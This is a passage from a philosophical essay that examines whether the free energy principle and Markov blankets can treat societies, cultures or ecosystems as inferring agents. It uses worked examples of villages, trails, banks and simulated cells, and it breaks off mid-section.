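Even if everybody agrees on the variables and the table of influences, there may be no Markov blanket, because a blanket is a fact about probabilities and the table records only direct influences. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that papers on the principle had used two definitions, neither of which implies the other. One requires that the inside and the outside not influence each other directly. The other requires that they be conditionally independent at steady state, given the present state of the blanket.

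In the firm, an angry customer calls R at the reception desk on Monday, and R tells A about the call. By Tuesday R has forgotten it, but A is still worried and the customer is still angry. Someone who knows R's and P's present states can therefore still learn about the customer by looking at A, even though the customer influenced A only through R.

Biehl and colleagues prove this with a system of four variables: the outside, the sensory state, the active state and the inside. Random noise disturbs each variable, which otherwise tends to return to zero. The inside and outside do not influence each other directly, and each influence that the partition allows has a strength of −2/3. Their figures imply that the inside and outside are still correlated, at about 0.15, when the sensory and active states are held fixed. In a second example, the inside and outside do influence each other directly,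 with a strength of about −0.08, but the effects cancel, so the two are independent given the sensory and active states. A society could therefore pass a statistical test for a blanket even if outsiders influenced its interior directly.

Some versions of the theory also assume that the circulating part of a system's motion, like the stirring in the coffee and cream example, doesn't couple the inside or the outside to any other kind of state. Biehl and colleagues show that this assumption and the ban on direct influence together turn the system into a chain from the outside to the sensory states, then to the active states, and then to the inside. In our firm, the receptionist could reach the clerks only through the press officer, and the press officer could reach the customers only through the receptionist. Few firms work like that, and "sensory" and "active" would probably no longer be good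 names for the two jobs.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) studied how often the required conditions hold in simple linear systems with weak influences, kept away from equilibrium. They found that the blanket and the restriction on circulation were "only valid for a very narrow space of parameters". Suitable systems needed a symmetry between perception and action that is unusual in living things. It seems unusual in institutions too, where a receptionist may take a hundred calls a day while the press officer issues one statement a month. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) reports similar difficulties in two standard models from physics.

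Aguilera and colleagues raise a second problem, which would remain even if a society had a perfect blanket. The link between blankets and inference concerns a system's average tendency over many possible histories, given the present state of its blanket, but what a particular system does next also depends on its own past. They compare this to saying that the members of a population maximize their fitness on average, which tells us little about what one animal will do. Averages are less useful for studying societies than for studying cells, because a biologist can observe thousands of similar cells, while a historian of France has only one case.

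Proponents accepted some of these criticisms. In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) wrote of Biehl and colleagues' observations that "some are correct and none confound the FEP". According to Bruineberg and colleagues, Friston and his co-authors have since stated the extra conditions more fully, and now acknowledge that a table of influences is not directly related to a blanket in Pearl's sense. This is a considerable concession in the case of societies, because *Variational ecology* had presented the table as all one needs.

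Another defence is to accept an approximate blanket. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) answers critics who argue that the principle can't cover some interesting systems because they have no blankets. It describes a "blanket index", which is zero for a strict blanket and rises as a system approaches dense coupling. It also cites work showing that, as systems gain more variables, the probability of finding a blanket between subsets of them approaches 1. Societies have a very large number of variables, so this result would support premise 1, but it would equally support the claim that people born on a Tuesday have a blanket. If nearly every large system contains blankets, finding one in a country doesn't show that it follows the country's border.

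The most promising repair replaces momentary states with whole histories, as in the version of the principle that *On Bayesian Mechanics* describes. In the firm, this means consulting R's complete call log and P's complete file of press releases. Monday's call is in the log, so knowing that A is worried on Tuesday adds no information about the customer. This works as long as separate random events affect the clerks and the customers, and the two groups were initially independent. It doesn't help with B, who talks to both A and the customers. B's log mixes their influences, so learning that A's remarks explain an entry still changes what we should infer about the customers.

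Recent statements of the principle are also more guarded. *Response to Karl Friston*, part of an exchange about idealization in theories of the mind, discusses a version in which a system's most likely internal paths minimize free energy. This implies only that the system looks as if it is inferring outside causes "under certain conditions". But none of these repairs specifies which variables to use, so they can't determine which of a society's many possible blankets is its boundary.

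Once somebody has chosen the variables, however, premise 1 becomes testable. For a firm, one could test whether adding warehouse stock to a year of order and shipping records improves a forecast of next month's demand. If it doesn't, those records may be a blanket for the stock. In the village, one could test whether the other households' decisions add any information about the weather beyond the reports of the household that watches the ford. They probably would, because the other households can also see the weather directly.

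## What a culture or an ecosystem would model and preserve

Even if somebody found a Markov blanket around our village, they would still have to show that the village keeps to a limited set of characteristic states, which is the argument's second premise. They would also have to say what the village's model is about. Both tasks depend on what we count as the village's internal states, because in this theory the internal states encode the system's beliefs.

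The word "society" covers more than one candidate for a single agent. A community is a set of people. A culture is a set of practices and shared expectations, such as the planting date and the trust in swallows, and it can persist after everyone who now follows it has died. An ecosystem is a set of species and their physical setting, which here would include the villagers, the oxen, the barley, the reeds and the river.

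| | Possible internal states | What they might track |
|---|---|---|
| Community | Beliefs and habits of the members | Weather, prices, neighbouring villages |
| Culture | The share of households that follow each practice, and lasting things such as ditches | Droughts and diseases, or the people themselves |
| Ecosystem | Numbers and metabolic rates of the species | Sunlight, rainfall |

Proponents move between these candidates, sometimes within one paper. In *Variational ecology*, Ramstead and colleagues count employees who deal only with other employees among an institution's internal states. For the surroundings that people build, they treat the altered parts as internal and the people as external. In a third passage, they seem to count people, trails and "cognitive gadgets" (inherited ideas, such as the concept of a canoe) together as internal states. If the villagers are internal, the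 village could have a model of the weather, but treating the ditches as internal and the villagers as external leads to the much stranger claim that the ditches have a model of the villagers.

### The trail in the park

*Variational ecology* relies on niche construction, the biologists' term for how organisms change their surroundings and so the conditions in which they and their descendants live. *Extended active inference* (Constant, Clark and colleagues, 2020) discusses earthworms, which are related to freshwater worms and still have kidneys that get rid of excess water. Such kidneys ought to be a handicap on land, but the worms' burrowing plausibly keeps the soil moist enough for the kidneys to work.

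The main human example is the desire path. People who cut across the grass in a park flatten it a little. Others see the faint line, guess that it leads somewhere useful and follow it, which wears it deeper. Eventually they make a dirt trail that nobody designed, and a newcomer can cross the park without a map because the trail is good evidence of where people like her have wanted to go.

Ramstead and colleagues describe this as learning by the niche. On their account, the niche's internal states are the parts of the ground that walkers have altered, and the hidden causes it models are regularities in the walkers' behaviour. Affordances, the possibilities for action that the park offers, lie between the two. Footsteps count as the niche's sensory input, and the visible trail that invites the next walker counts as its action. The niche therefore "appears to learn about and predict the behaviour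 of each agent". They restrict this to changes that organisms cause, which excludes the marks of a tsunami, and add that grass records such changes more readily than concrete.

Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018) simulated a desire path in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*. An artificial walker has to get from one corner of an eight-by-eight grid to another, preferably without stepping on closed squares, but it can tell whether a square is open only by standing on it. It counts how often it has found each square open or closed and bases its expectations on these counts. The ground has its own counts for each square, which determine the real probability that the square will be open. Whenever the walker visits a square, the program adds one to the ground's "open" count for that square.

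The larger the starting counts, the more slowly each side changes. Suppose a square resembling grass begins with a count of 1 for "closed" and practically 0 for "open". After four visits, its probability of being open is 4/5, or 80 percent. If a square resembling concrete begins with a count of 16 for "closed", four visits raise that probability only to 4/20, or 20 percent.

A walker that learns quickly gives up on a closed square after one visit, so it never observes that its step has begun to open the square. A walker that learns slowly keeps taking the same shortcut and opens it without any information that it is doing so. The trail doesn't always help. The fast learner on hard ground had the lowest free energy, and this was the only pairing in which no clear trail emerged. On soft ground, the fast learner did worse because it kept changing the surroundings it was trying to predict, while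 the slow learner's free energy gradually fell as the trail formed.

The simulation shows how walkers and ground can shape each other, but it gives little reason to think the ground has a model. The two counting rules look alike because the programmers wrote them that way. Unlike the ground, the walker also has preferences and chooses its moves by their expected free energy. The paper acknowledges that its environment is "merely reactive" and forms no expectations about the walker.

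### A blanket has two sides

Besides the simulation, there is an earlier and more general argument for a learning niche. *A variational approach to niche construction* (Constant, Ramstead and colleagues, 2018) relies on the same swap of labels that makes the valley infer the village. An organism and its niche share one blanket, so mathematically they "must be *inferring each other*". According to the paper, this gives both of them "the status of agent".

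*Extended active inference* contains the corresponding formula for the niche:

F(a, η) = KL(q_η(μ) || p(μ|a)) − ln p(a)

Here a stands for the walkers' actions, μ for their internal states and η for the state of the ground. The state of the ground encodes the belief q_η, a probability distribution over the walkers' internal states. The formula is the ordinary one for free energy with the roles of the walkers and the ground swapped. Its last term is the surprise of an action, which is low for a step along the worn trail and high for a step into the pond.

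But this reasoning applies to the surroundings of any system with a blanket, living or not. It would mean that a laboratory dish models the bacteria in it and the air in a room models the thermostat. If the park models the walkers only in this sense, we learn nothing about cultures by being told that they have models too.

The restriction to changes that organisms cause doesn't solve this, because it isn't part of the mathematics. Rain can cut a gully beside the trail. The gully records where water has run, and later rain follows it and deepens it. The restriction excludes the gully only because rain is not alive. Concrete would also still count as a model. In the terms of the 2018 paper, surroundings that hardly yield to an organism hold "very precise beliefs", so a pavement would hold very precise beliefs about pedestrians.

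Constant, Ramstead and colleagues illustrate mutual inference with two simulated songbirds, one of which stands for the environment. The bird with less precise beliefs about the song learns from the other. But the programmers gave both birds generative models, so the example can't show that soil or a system of ditches has one.

In *Extended active inference*, Constant and colleagues are more careful. They say they use the symmetry only as a modelling "analogue" and don't claim that we should interpret brains and niches alike. This use of the mathematics is reasonable, but it supports only the description thesis. Defending the stronger claim requires finding something that one side of the blanket has and the other lacks.

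Kirchhoff and colleagues hold that a living thing needs a generative model with temporal depth, which lets it compare courses of action by their likely results. Two pendulums that synchronize on a shared beam have no such model. By this standard, a person walking a trail has one but the trail doesn't, since nothing in the ground compares next month's possible routes. A village council that debates where to dig a ditch does compare possible futures. But the council consists of people, so temporal depth is a reason to attribute a model to the community rather than the culture.

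### A tradition that tracks what nobody knows

A culture can also carry information about something other than its own members. Constant and colleagues take an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Spices generally have no nutritional value, and many contain ingredients that people dislike at first, but some of these ingredients kill germs in meat. Most cooks don't know this and cook as they learned to. Constant and colleagues conclude that the tradition, rather than any individual, tracks the relationship between spices, germs and illness.

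This is a better case than the trail because the information is about the outside world and no cook knows it. The village's planting date could be a similar case if it suited a drought cycle too long for anyone to remember.

Still, tree rings track rainfall, and few people would say that a tree trunk has a model of the weather. The case for a model would be stronger if the cooking tradition also responded to new conditions. Refrigeration, for example, reduces the benefit of killing germs with spices. If recipes became milder wherever refrigerators arrived, and did so faster where spoiled meat had caused more illness, the tradition would be tracking its supposed hidden cause. If the food stayed spicy because people had come to like it, the tradition would only be preserving an old correlation.

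The paper also complicates the claim by saying that spicing traditions encode a "generative process", a term that this literature normally uses for the real causes of observations rather than a model of those causes. On that reading, the tradition is part of the world that cooks learn about, and the cooks have the models.

### The biosphere

*Future climates* (Rubin, Parr and colleagues, 2020) applies the principle to the largest ecosystem, the Earth as a whole. It starts from James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis's Gaia hypothesis that life keeps the Earth fit for life. *Resurrecting Gaia* (Montgomery and Hipólito, 2023) gives the main motivation for the hypothesis, which is that the Earth's temperature has stayed within the range life needs even though the sun's output has risen by at least 30 percent since life began.

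Rubin and colleagues assign the four kinds of state as follows:

- The internal states are the metabolic rates of the biosphere.
- The external states are solar radiation at the Earth's surface.
- The active states are changes in the greenhouse effect and in albedo, the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects.
- The sensory states are changes in global temperature driven by the oceans.

Sunlight warms the oceans, and their temperature affects how fast organisms live and grow. The organisms in turn change the atmosphere and the colour of the land, which changes how much sunlight reaches the surface or stays there as heat. "Future climates: Markov blankets and active inference in the biosphere" describes this loop as the biosphere "actively inferring" solar radiation.

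A strength of the proposal is that it specifies its variables, which makes it easier to criticize than a general remark about nations. One problem is that plants use sunlight directly in photosynthesis, without waiting for the oceans to warm, so an external state appears to influence the internal states without passing through the blanket. A defender could add the light that reaches the leaves as another sensory state, but would then have to check the blanket again. The symmetry problem also returns, because the same reasoning would imply that solar radiation at the surface infers the metabolism of the biosphere.

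The Daisyworld simulation shows how a planet could regulate its temperature without inferring anything. It has only black daisies, which absorb light, and white daisies, which reflect it. Under a weak sun, the black daisies are warmer and spread, which warms the planet. As the sun grows brighter, the white daisies do better because they stay cooler, and their spread cools the planet. The temperature stays close to what suits daisies over a wide range of sunlight. Montgomery and Hipólito, who favour the Gaia hypothesis, report that competition among the daisies is enough to explain this. They call the hypothesis a perspective, to be judged by its usefulness, and say that it can at worst be "unpragmatic, but not false". Such a perspective can guide research, but it isn't evidence that the biosphere has a model.

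### Natural selection and whole ecosystems

Veit and Browning (2022), in *Life, Mind, Agency*, object that the free energy principle leaves out evolution. They ask how minimizing free energy helps an organism survive and reproduce. They see no reason to believe the answer proponents have sometimes given, that fitness and low free energy are the same thing, because the accuracy of an animal's predictions and the number of its offspring seem to be different quantities.

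In the dark room problem, an animal that wanted only to avoid surprise could sit in a dark, silent room, where almost nothing unpredictable happens, until it starved. The 2018 desire-path paper gives the usual reply that people don't expect to spend long periods in dark rooms, so being in one would surprise them, though it might not surprise a bat. Klein, in *What do predictive coders want?*, grants that the free energy principle might escape the problem, but only by becoming a highly idealized model that is literally false of the world.

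The usual reply also has to explain where the helpful expectations come from. For animals, natural selection explains this well. Animals that expected darkness and acted on it left few descendants, so the survivors expect roughly what keeps them alive. This makes the objection less damaging to a theory of organisms that draws on evolutionary biology.

The same answer doesn't apply as easily to ecosystems, because selection rarely acts on them as wholes. For that to happen, there would have to be many ecosystems that differ from one another, produce new ecosystems at different rates and pass on their differences. An experimenter could arrange this with flasks of pond water by starting each new batch from the flask that did best. In nature, a burnt forest regrows from seeds that arrive from many places, so it has no single parent forest. Constant, Ramstead and colleagues report a related argument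 by the biologist Richard Dawkins that a good beaver dam helps the builder's own offspring, and so can preserve the genes for dam-building. On his view, the dam's effects on other species, such as creating a pond that suits frogs, are by-products.

Montgomery and Hipólito reply that a version of natural selection can operate without reproduction, by favouring whatever lasts. This may usefully extend the theory when there are many cases to compare, but we have only one biosphere, and nobody would be here to discuss it if it had failed. We can therefore learn little from its long survival about whether anything made that survival likely.

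Cultures fall in between. Villages differ in their planting dates, copy their neighbours and sometimes lose people to places with better harvests, so helpful practices can spread, but so can harmful ones. Irrigation protects a village from drought, as Ramstead and colleagues note, but in some soils it brings up salt that ruins the fields decades later. Selection gives some reason to expect that an old custom has been useful to somebody, but not that it keeps the whole society going.

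### Which states, and over what period

Rubin, Da Costa and Friston (2021), in *Earth system resilience through planetary active inference*, define the Earth's resilience as "the self-maintenance of a non-equilibrium steady-state". Whether the Earth is maintaining itself in this sense depends on which steady state they mean. Rockström (2026) writes in *We Are in the Anthropocene Now What* that Earth scientists define the Anthropocene, the proposed age of human dominance, by large global departures from the conditions of the Holocene, the roughly 11,700 years since the last ice age. Measured against the Holocene, the biosphere is leaving its characteristic states. The last 800,000 years included about eleven cycles of cold and warm periods, so on that scale even an ice age would be ordinary.

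The same difficulty is worse for societies. The derivation in the desire-path paper starts from recurrence. Its example is a rabbit that eats, shelters, sleeps and mates. Because the rabbit keeps returning to these situations, we can treat the share of time it spends in each as a probability. But a society industrializes once, and it may convert to a new religion and never return to the old one, so we can't get probabilities for its states in the same way.

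Suppose we have 300 years of records for a country in which most people farmed for the first 200 years and most have worked in factories and offices for the last 100. A model fitted to the first two centuries might assign a probability of one in a thousand to a year in which most people don't farm. The surprise of the present year is about 6.9 under that model. In a model fitted to all three centuries, such years have a probability of one third and a surprise of 1.1. If we use only the last century, the surprise is almost zero. All three calculations are correct, so we can't use the mathematics to decide whether this country has kept to its characteristic states.

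Survival helps to settle which states an animal has to preserve. A human body at 29 or 41°C is in danger whatever period we study. A country whose people leave farming is not in comparable danger, and most of them may live longer than their grandparents did. Somebody therefore has to decide which features make it the same society, and those who decide may have an interest in the answer. For example, royalists may regard monarchy as a country's natural condition, while republicans see a long history of resistance to kings.

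Splits are even harder to interpret. When Czechoslovakia became two countries in 1993, one system may have ended, it may have divided as a cell does, or there may have been two systems all along. Each interpretation implies a different set of states for the society to preserve.

A proponent could choose more general states that survive industrialization and conversion, such as having enough food, raising children and settling most disputes without killing. But nearly every lasting society has these, so a model made up of such expectations would be much the same for medieval Japan and modern Norway, and would contain little of what we normally call a culture.

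Another option is to treat upheavals as parts of a cycle. A steady state can include circulation, and Ramstead and colleagues recommend it in *On Bayesian Mechanics* for modelling biological rhythms. The farming year fits this well and the rise and fall of dynasties might, but a change that never reverses doesn't.

In the derivation that Millidge and colleagues set out, the steady-state assumption covers the system and its surroundings together, so the probabilities of different states of the village's climate, markets and neighbours would also have to stay constant. In their reply to Biehl and colleagues, Friston and colleagues say that they assume the steady state "stipulatively". That is a legitimate way to study systems that have a steady state, but it doesn't show that a particular society has one.

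Gömöri (2025), in *Representing Institutions*, argues that the philosopher Francesco Guala's account of institutions explains stability but not cultural change, and proposes an alternative based on the free energy principle. A version of the principle that assumes a steady state would be open to the same criticism.

### Probabilities of whole histories

Proponents respond to these objections by dropping the requirement of a steady state. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) formulate the principle in terms of the paths a system takes through time. The system tends to follow the least surprising path, and a steady state is only a special case. *On Bayesian Mechanics* describes the two versions as equivalent in the long run if a steady state exists. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), a reply to Aguilera and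 colleagues, concedes that the steady-state version is "simply not an apt description" of certain systems and recommends the path-based version for systems whose statistics change.

The reply also makes a distinction that is useful for cultures, between systems that only return to their most likely state after a disturbance and systems that follow their most likely state as it moves. A village that returned to the same planting date after every bad year would be the first kind. If the rains came a week earlier each decade and the planting date moved with them, the village would be the second kind, which looks much more like tracking the weather. The path version can describe this second behavior, and a historian could check for it in the records.

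The path version does remove social change as a counterexample. Suppose a farming society has a 5 percent chance of industrializing in every generation and never goes back once it does. It is certain to industrialize in the long run, so the steady-state probability of farming is zero, which makes the older version useless for a society that still farms. But every possible history has a probability. The chance of farming for ten more generations is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, which gives a surprise of 0.51. The chance of industrializing in exactly the tenth generation is 0.95⁹ × 0.05, or about 0.03, which gives a surprise of 3.5.

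But the least surprising history again depends on the period chosen. Over ten generations, the least surprising single history is that the society never industrializes. Over 100 generations, it is that the society industrializes immediately, which has a probability of 0.05, compared with 0.006 for never industrializing. This example has sudden jumps, while the theory's equations describe gradual motion with random noise, where the least surprising path is the one without the noise. But a king's unexpected conversion or a successful coup then counts as noise, so the least surprising path leaves out the events that historians most want to explain.

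The path version has a more basic problem. The original premise is that a society preserves something, but in the path version a society only tends to follow its likely paths. A society that is falling apart can do that too, as can a melting snowman. The path version therefore keeps the description by giving up premise 2, at least as a claim about what societies preserve. It also needs probabilities for a society's possible histories, and we observe only one of them. Historians could estimate a typical path by pooling many countries that industrialized, but this would show a regularity among countries, and it would take further evidence to show that any one country has a model of its own future.

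### Expected states and good states

Proponents often describe a system's characteristic states as its expected or preferred ones, which makes them sound desirable. The desire-path paper goes from observing that adaptive agents usually occupy their characteristic states to claiming that occupying those states is enough to be adaptive. This is harmless for body temperature, since the usual temperature is also healthy. The philosopher Colin Klein, whom Veit and Browning quote, warns of "a wedge between what is typical and what is good".

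Low surprise does not make a regime good for the people who live under it, as a stable tyranny shows. Suppose a regime has held no free election for 50 years, and a model fitted to those years gives another year without one a probability of 0.98. The surprise is 0.02 nats for that year and 3.9 nats for a year with a free election. The end of the regime would also be extremely surprising in this technical sense. In the vocabulary of active inference, police who arrest the organizers of a protest bring about the observations that the model predicts. Citizens may also find one another very predictable, because everybody knows what not to say in public.

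One could instead give the society a model that expects free and well-fed citizens, so that tyranny has high free energy. But 50 years of repression would be poor evidence that the society has such a model. Whoever chose it would be relying on a view about how people ought to live, and would have to defend that view separately.

Similar problems arise with smaller things, such as a trail through a park. Ramstead and colleagues suggest that shared affordances carry moral meaning, so that the trail means both a way through the park and "you shall not be late to your appointment". The trail is evidence that many people walk there. A trail across a graveyard would be equally good evidence of that, but it wouldn't show that someone who thinks they should go round is wrong.

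Montgomery and Hipólito's account of climate change has the same gap. They call humanity's failure to act a "maladaptive symptom" and attribute it to an imbalance between active and sensory states. But industrial societies have regularly burned coal and oil for well over a century, so a model fitted to their behaviour would predict that they will continue. The case for stopping rests on the harm that warming does to people and other living things.

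## Whether members' free energies add up to a group's

Premise 4 of the argument is that the generative model belongs to the society and not only to its members. Proponents support it most directly by arguing that members' free energies can be summed. In *Variational ecology*, Ramstead and colleagues call variational free energy an extensive quantity, one that grows with the size of the system, as mass does. They infer that we can add up the members' free energies "to describe the behaviour of the ensemble".

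In *Multiscale integration*, Ramstead and colleagues also add the free energies of all the scales together. If a group's free energy is its members' total, adding the group's free energy to theirs counts every member twice. Avoiding this would require computing the group's free energy from a model at its own scale, and the paper doesn't provide one for a society.

### Eight cells that find their places

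Both papers rely on the simulation of eight identical cells. In *Knowing one's place*, by Friston, Levin and colleagues (2015), the cells had to form a simple creature with a head, body and tail. The cells start at the same spot on a flat surface, and each can move and release four chemical signals, which weaken with distance. They share a model that is in effect a table of what a cell should release and sense at each place in the finished shape. The hidden cause each cell has to infer is its own place in that table.

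In a run of 32 time steps, the total free energy rose briefly because the cells dispersed too fast, then fell steeply. By about the eighth step the cells had begun to differentiate. The run was stopped early, while there was still mild confusion between head and body cells and between body and tail cells. In another run, the half-formed creature was cut in two after eight steps and the cells in each part were duplicated. Both parts re-formed the whole shape, although the one made from head cells took longer.

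The recovery is impressive because no cell directs the others. But it depends on the plan that the programmers gave every cell, which is part of a model that Friston and colleagues call "fairly arbitrary". They also imposed chemical gradients from outside, which they say are not strictly necessary but make the result more robust in groups of more than four cells. When they suppressed these gradients, the cells didn't migrate far enough and their identities remained ambiguous.

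Given the shared table, every cell senses what it expects once the shape is finished. Each cell's free energy is then at its lowest, so the total is too. *Multiscale integration* calls it remarkable that the cells, acting separately, lowered the free energy of the ensemble, but the programmers had guaranteed that one arrangement would suit every cell. No arrangement suits every villager when they all want the ditch water in the same dry week.

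Friston and colleagues justify the sum by saying that the cells' beliefs are conditionally independent given the signals they sense. Free energy is a divergence plus a surprise, and conditional independence justifies adding only the divergences. They add up if the exact posterior splits into a separate factor for each cell. The surprises add up only if the signals are independent of one another, and here each cell's signals come largely from the other cells.

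### Two readings of one river

The river example shows how much this matters. Suppose one villager checks the ford on Monday and another on Thursday, and both find the river low. They share the earlier model, in which a low river has a surprise of 1.05 and raises the probability of a dry year from 0.25 to 0.57. Each adopts the exact posterior, so each has a free energy of 1.05, and the sum is 2.10. Written out, the sum is

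F₁ + F₂ = KL(q₁q₂ || p(s₁|o₁) p(s₂|o₂)) − ln [p(o₁) p(o₂)]

This is the free energy of a joint model in which s₁ and s₂ are independent, so the year can be dry for one villager and wet for the other.

Now suppose that both readings come from the same year, and that whatever else affects the river on Monday is unrelated to what affects it on Thursday. Two low readings then have a probability of 0.25 × 0.8² + 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.19. Their joint surprise is 1.66, and the probability of a dry year rises to 0.16/0.19, or 0.84.

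| Readings | Sum of separate surprises | Surprise with one shared year | Probability of a dry year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 2.10 | 1.66 | 0.84 |
| Low, normal | 1.48 | 1.83 | 0.25 |
| Normal, normal | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

When the readings conflict, the members' free energies add up to less than the surprise under the shared-year model. Free energy is never less than surprise, so the sum can't be the free energy of a group that uses that model.

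*Variational ecology* compares the total to the way statisticians accumulate evidence from successive sources. But after one low reading, a statistician would think a dry year more likely and raise the probability of a second low reading from 0.35 to 0.54. The second reading's surprise would then be 0.61 instead of 1.05, and the two surprises would add up to 1.66. Adding 1.05 twice gives 2.10 because it omits this update.

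The sum can even rise when the villagers become better informed by pooling what they know. Suppose they talk on Thursday evening and both move to 0.84. If we still score each belief against that villager's own reading, each free energy rises from 1.05 to 1.22, and the sum rises to 2.44. If we instead score each belief against both readings, each free energy is 1.66, and the sum is 3.32 because it counts every reading twice.

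Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026), in *From joint attention to shared symbols*, derive the missing term for two agents who attend to the same object. They subtract the expected logarithm of a ratio from the sum of the agents' free energies. The ratio is the joint probability of the agents' internal states if one object caused both, divided by their joint probability if separate objects did. For our two low readings, the ratio is 0.19/0.35², and its logarithm is 0.44, which is the gap between 2.10 and 1.66. For larger groups, Taniguchi and colleagues add up such terms over pairs and scale them down, but they distinguish this from a model in which everyone observes one object, so the correction that is exact for two villagers may not be exact for a group of two hundred.

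Some proponents don't add up members' free energies. *An active inference model of collective intelligence* (2021), for example, defines the system's free energy separately, using the distribution of its agents' positions.

### A bank run

Even a correct total of the members' free energies would not necessarily measure how well the group is doing. Suppose a bank owes its 10,000 depositors 100 million dollars and has cash and loans worth 110 million, provided that it can wait for its borrowers to repay. After a rumour, every depositor is 95 percent sure that there will be a queue at the bank in the morning, and plans to join it and withdraw everything. The queue forms, and the bank has to sell its loans in a hurry. It raises just enough to repay everybody, but it fails. Each depositor's surprise at seeing the queue is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, so their total free energy is about 513. The total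 would have been the same on a quiet morning if every depositor had been 95 percent sure of one.

A defender could include the bank's owners and staff, who were probably very surprised that morning. That would raise the total, but only by counting more surprised people. The total still wouldn't depend on whether the bank can pay its debts, which a model belonging to the bank would presumably have to track.

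Because free energy is extensive, the total can also fall when a group shrinks. If 400 villagers have an average free energy of 1.05, the total is 420. If half of them leave and the average stays the same, the total drops to 210. Dividing by the number of members avoids this absurd result, but an average is not extensive.

Expected free energy, the quantity for evaluating plans, might give better results because it includes the members' preferences. *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2024) tested this with simulated players in repeated games. Each player minimized its own expected free energy, and the researchers tracked the sum. In the Stag Hunt, players do best if they hunt a stag together, but a player who hunts alone avoids the risk that the others won't turn up. Depositors deciding whether to leave their money in a shaky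 bank face a similar choice.

When all three players were needed to catch the stag, all 50 runs ended with nobody cooperating, which gave a higher sum than full cooperation would have. When two were enough, all three cooperated in every run. Playing the easier version first built trust and steered the players towards cooperation in the harder one. In three-player Chicken, where each player hopes that the others will give way, the sum rose as the players settled into a stable pattern, because two of them had to accept the worse option. Here the sum does reflect the bad outcome, but the members don't reliably lower it by trying to lower their own expected free energies.

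Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues (2026), in *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics*, add a term for effects that arise only when several agents act together. They prove that, for agents with limited rationality and local information, the stationary points of this collective free energy correspond to approximate Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. A bank run can be a Nash equilibrium, since a depositor who leaves the queue while everyone else stays only risks losing money. The theorem therefore connects collective free energy with stability, but not with the bank's survival.

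### Conditions for a group-level model

The sum of the members' free energies measures how well they are doing by their own models, and it is the free energy of a joint model if their observations are independent. If one arrangement suits every member, as with the cells, we can describe the group as moving towards the lowest total, which gives the description thesis some support in such cases. But *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) discusses the average free energy of an ensemble only for exchangeable particles, which could swap places without changing any probabilities, and a firm's receptionist and clerks are not exchangeable.

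The members' free energies can support premise 4 only if the members have a common model that includes the causes they share. Proponents accept this, at least in part. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022) holds that "intelligence at any scale requires a shared generative model", and predicts that agents who interact will come to share at least some parts of one. That may often happen, but neighbours can trade for decades and still disagree about what causes droughts.

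The members' preferences also have to be aligned closely enough that lowering one member's free energy doesn't raise another's. The programmers arranged this for the cells. For the hunters, it depended on the rules of the game and what they had learned about one another.

Finally, the group must not count the same information twice, which is easy to do when people exchange conclusions instead of observations. If our two villagers each report only "0.57" and multiply their odds, they get 16 to 9, or a probability of 0.64, instead of 0.84. Both reports already include the prior expectation of a wet year, so multiplying them counts it twice. In *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference*, Wu, Imani and colleagues (2026) correct for this in a team of n robots by multiplying their beliefs and then dividing by the common prior n − 1 times. For the two villagers, dividing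 by the prior once gives 0.84.

Wu and colleagues find a similar error in planning. If each robot counts everything it could learn at the most informative spot as its own contribution, they all go there. In our example, one river reading yields an expected 0.15 nats of information about the year, but two together yield only 0.25 because they partly repeat each other. Correcting how the robots combine their beliefs afterwards doesn't help, since they have already made the redundant trips.

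Repeated exchanges can be worse. If two villagers who have not looked at the river keep multiplying their beliefs, their probability of a dry year falls from 0.25 to 0.10 and then to 0.01. *Belief sharing* (Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2024) describes such an echo chamber between two simulated agents searching for an object. They began with a slight belief that it was in one of two places and grew more and more confident without any new evidence. In another simulation, four agents started out sure of the wrong place and still believed in it after visiting it and finding nothing. Both problems disappeared when the agents shared only what their latest observation implied, not their prior beliefs. Still, across all starting positions, agents that shared their full beliefs found the object about as often as those that shared only the evidence, and both kinds did better than agents that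 didn't communicate. Double counting therefore does not always make a group perform worse in practice, even though it prevents the group's belief from being the correct posterior.

A group could meet all three conditions and still have no model apart from its members' models. If both villagers know about both readings, each can work out the 0.84, just as each cell had the whole shape in its table. A custom that combines reports without anyone doing the inference would be better evidence for premise 4. Suppose each household that finds the river low leaves a stone at the ditch gate, and the village sows drought-resistant barley only when there are two stones. Suppose also that this barley is worth sowing only if the probability of a dry year is above 0.7. A household that relied on its own reading would stay at 0.57 and never sow the barley, while the village sows it in exactly the years when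 the pooled probability is 0.84. The village's sowing would fit a model with two readings and one shared year, even if nobody there had such a model. Evidence for this would come from comparing the sowing records with the two models' predictions, not from adding up the households' free energies.

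## Simulations that look for a group-level model

In a real village with a custom like the two stones at the ditch gate, it would be hard to rule out that an experienced farmer worked out the right answer and persuaded everyone else. In a simulation, the programmer can rule this out because they wrote every member's model.

Waade and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of hardly any work that had recovered a group's generative model and compared it with the members' models. They think the main reason is that a group's model is hard to recover, because modellers write the members' models into a simulation but have to work out the group's. The one partial exception they named was a 2022 study that derived a group's model mathematically for a special case.

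### Choosing or deriving the group's model

The easiest approach is to decide in advance what the group expects. In *An active inference model of collective intelligence*, Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor put two simulated agents on a ring of 60 cells. Each agent had a private target and a target it shared with its partner. It had to infer its position from a chemical signal, which one agent detected well and the other hardly at all. In some conditions the weak agent could also learn about its own position by watching its partner, which the paper calls theory of mind. In some conditions both agents gave up their private targets, which the paper calls goal alignment. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 180 times.

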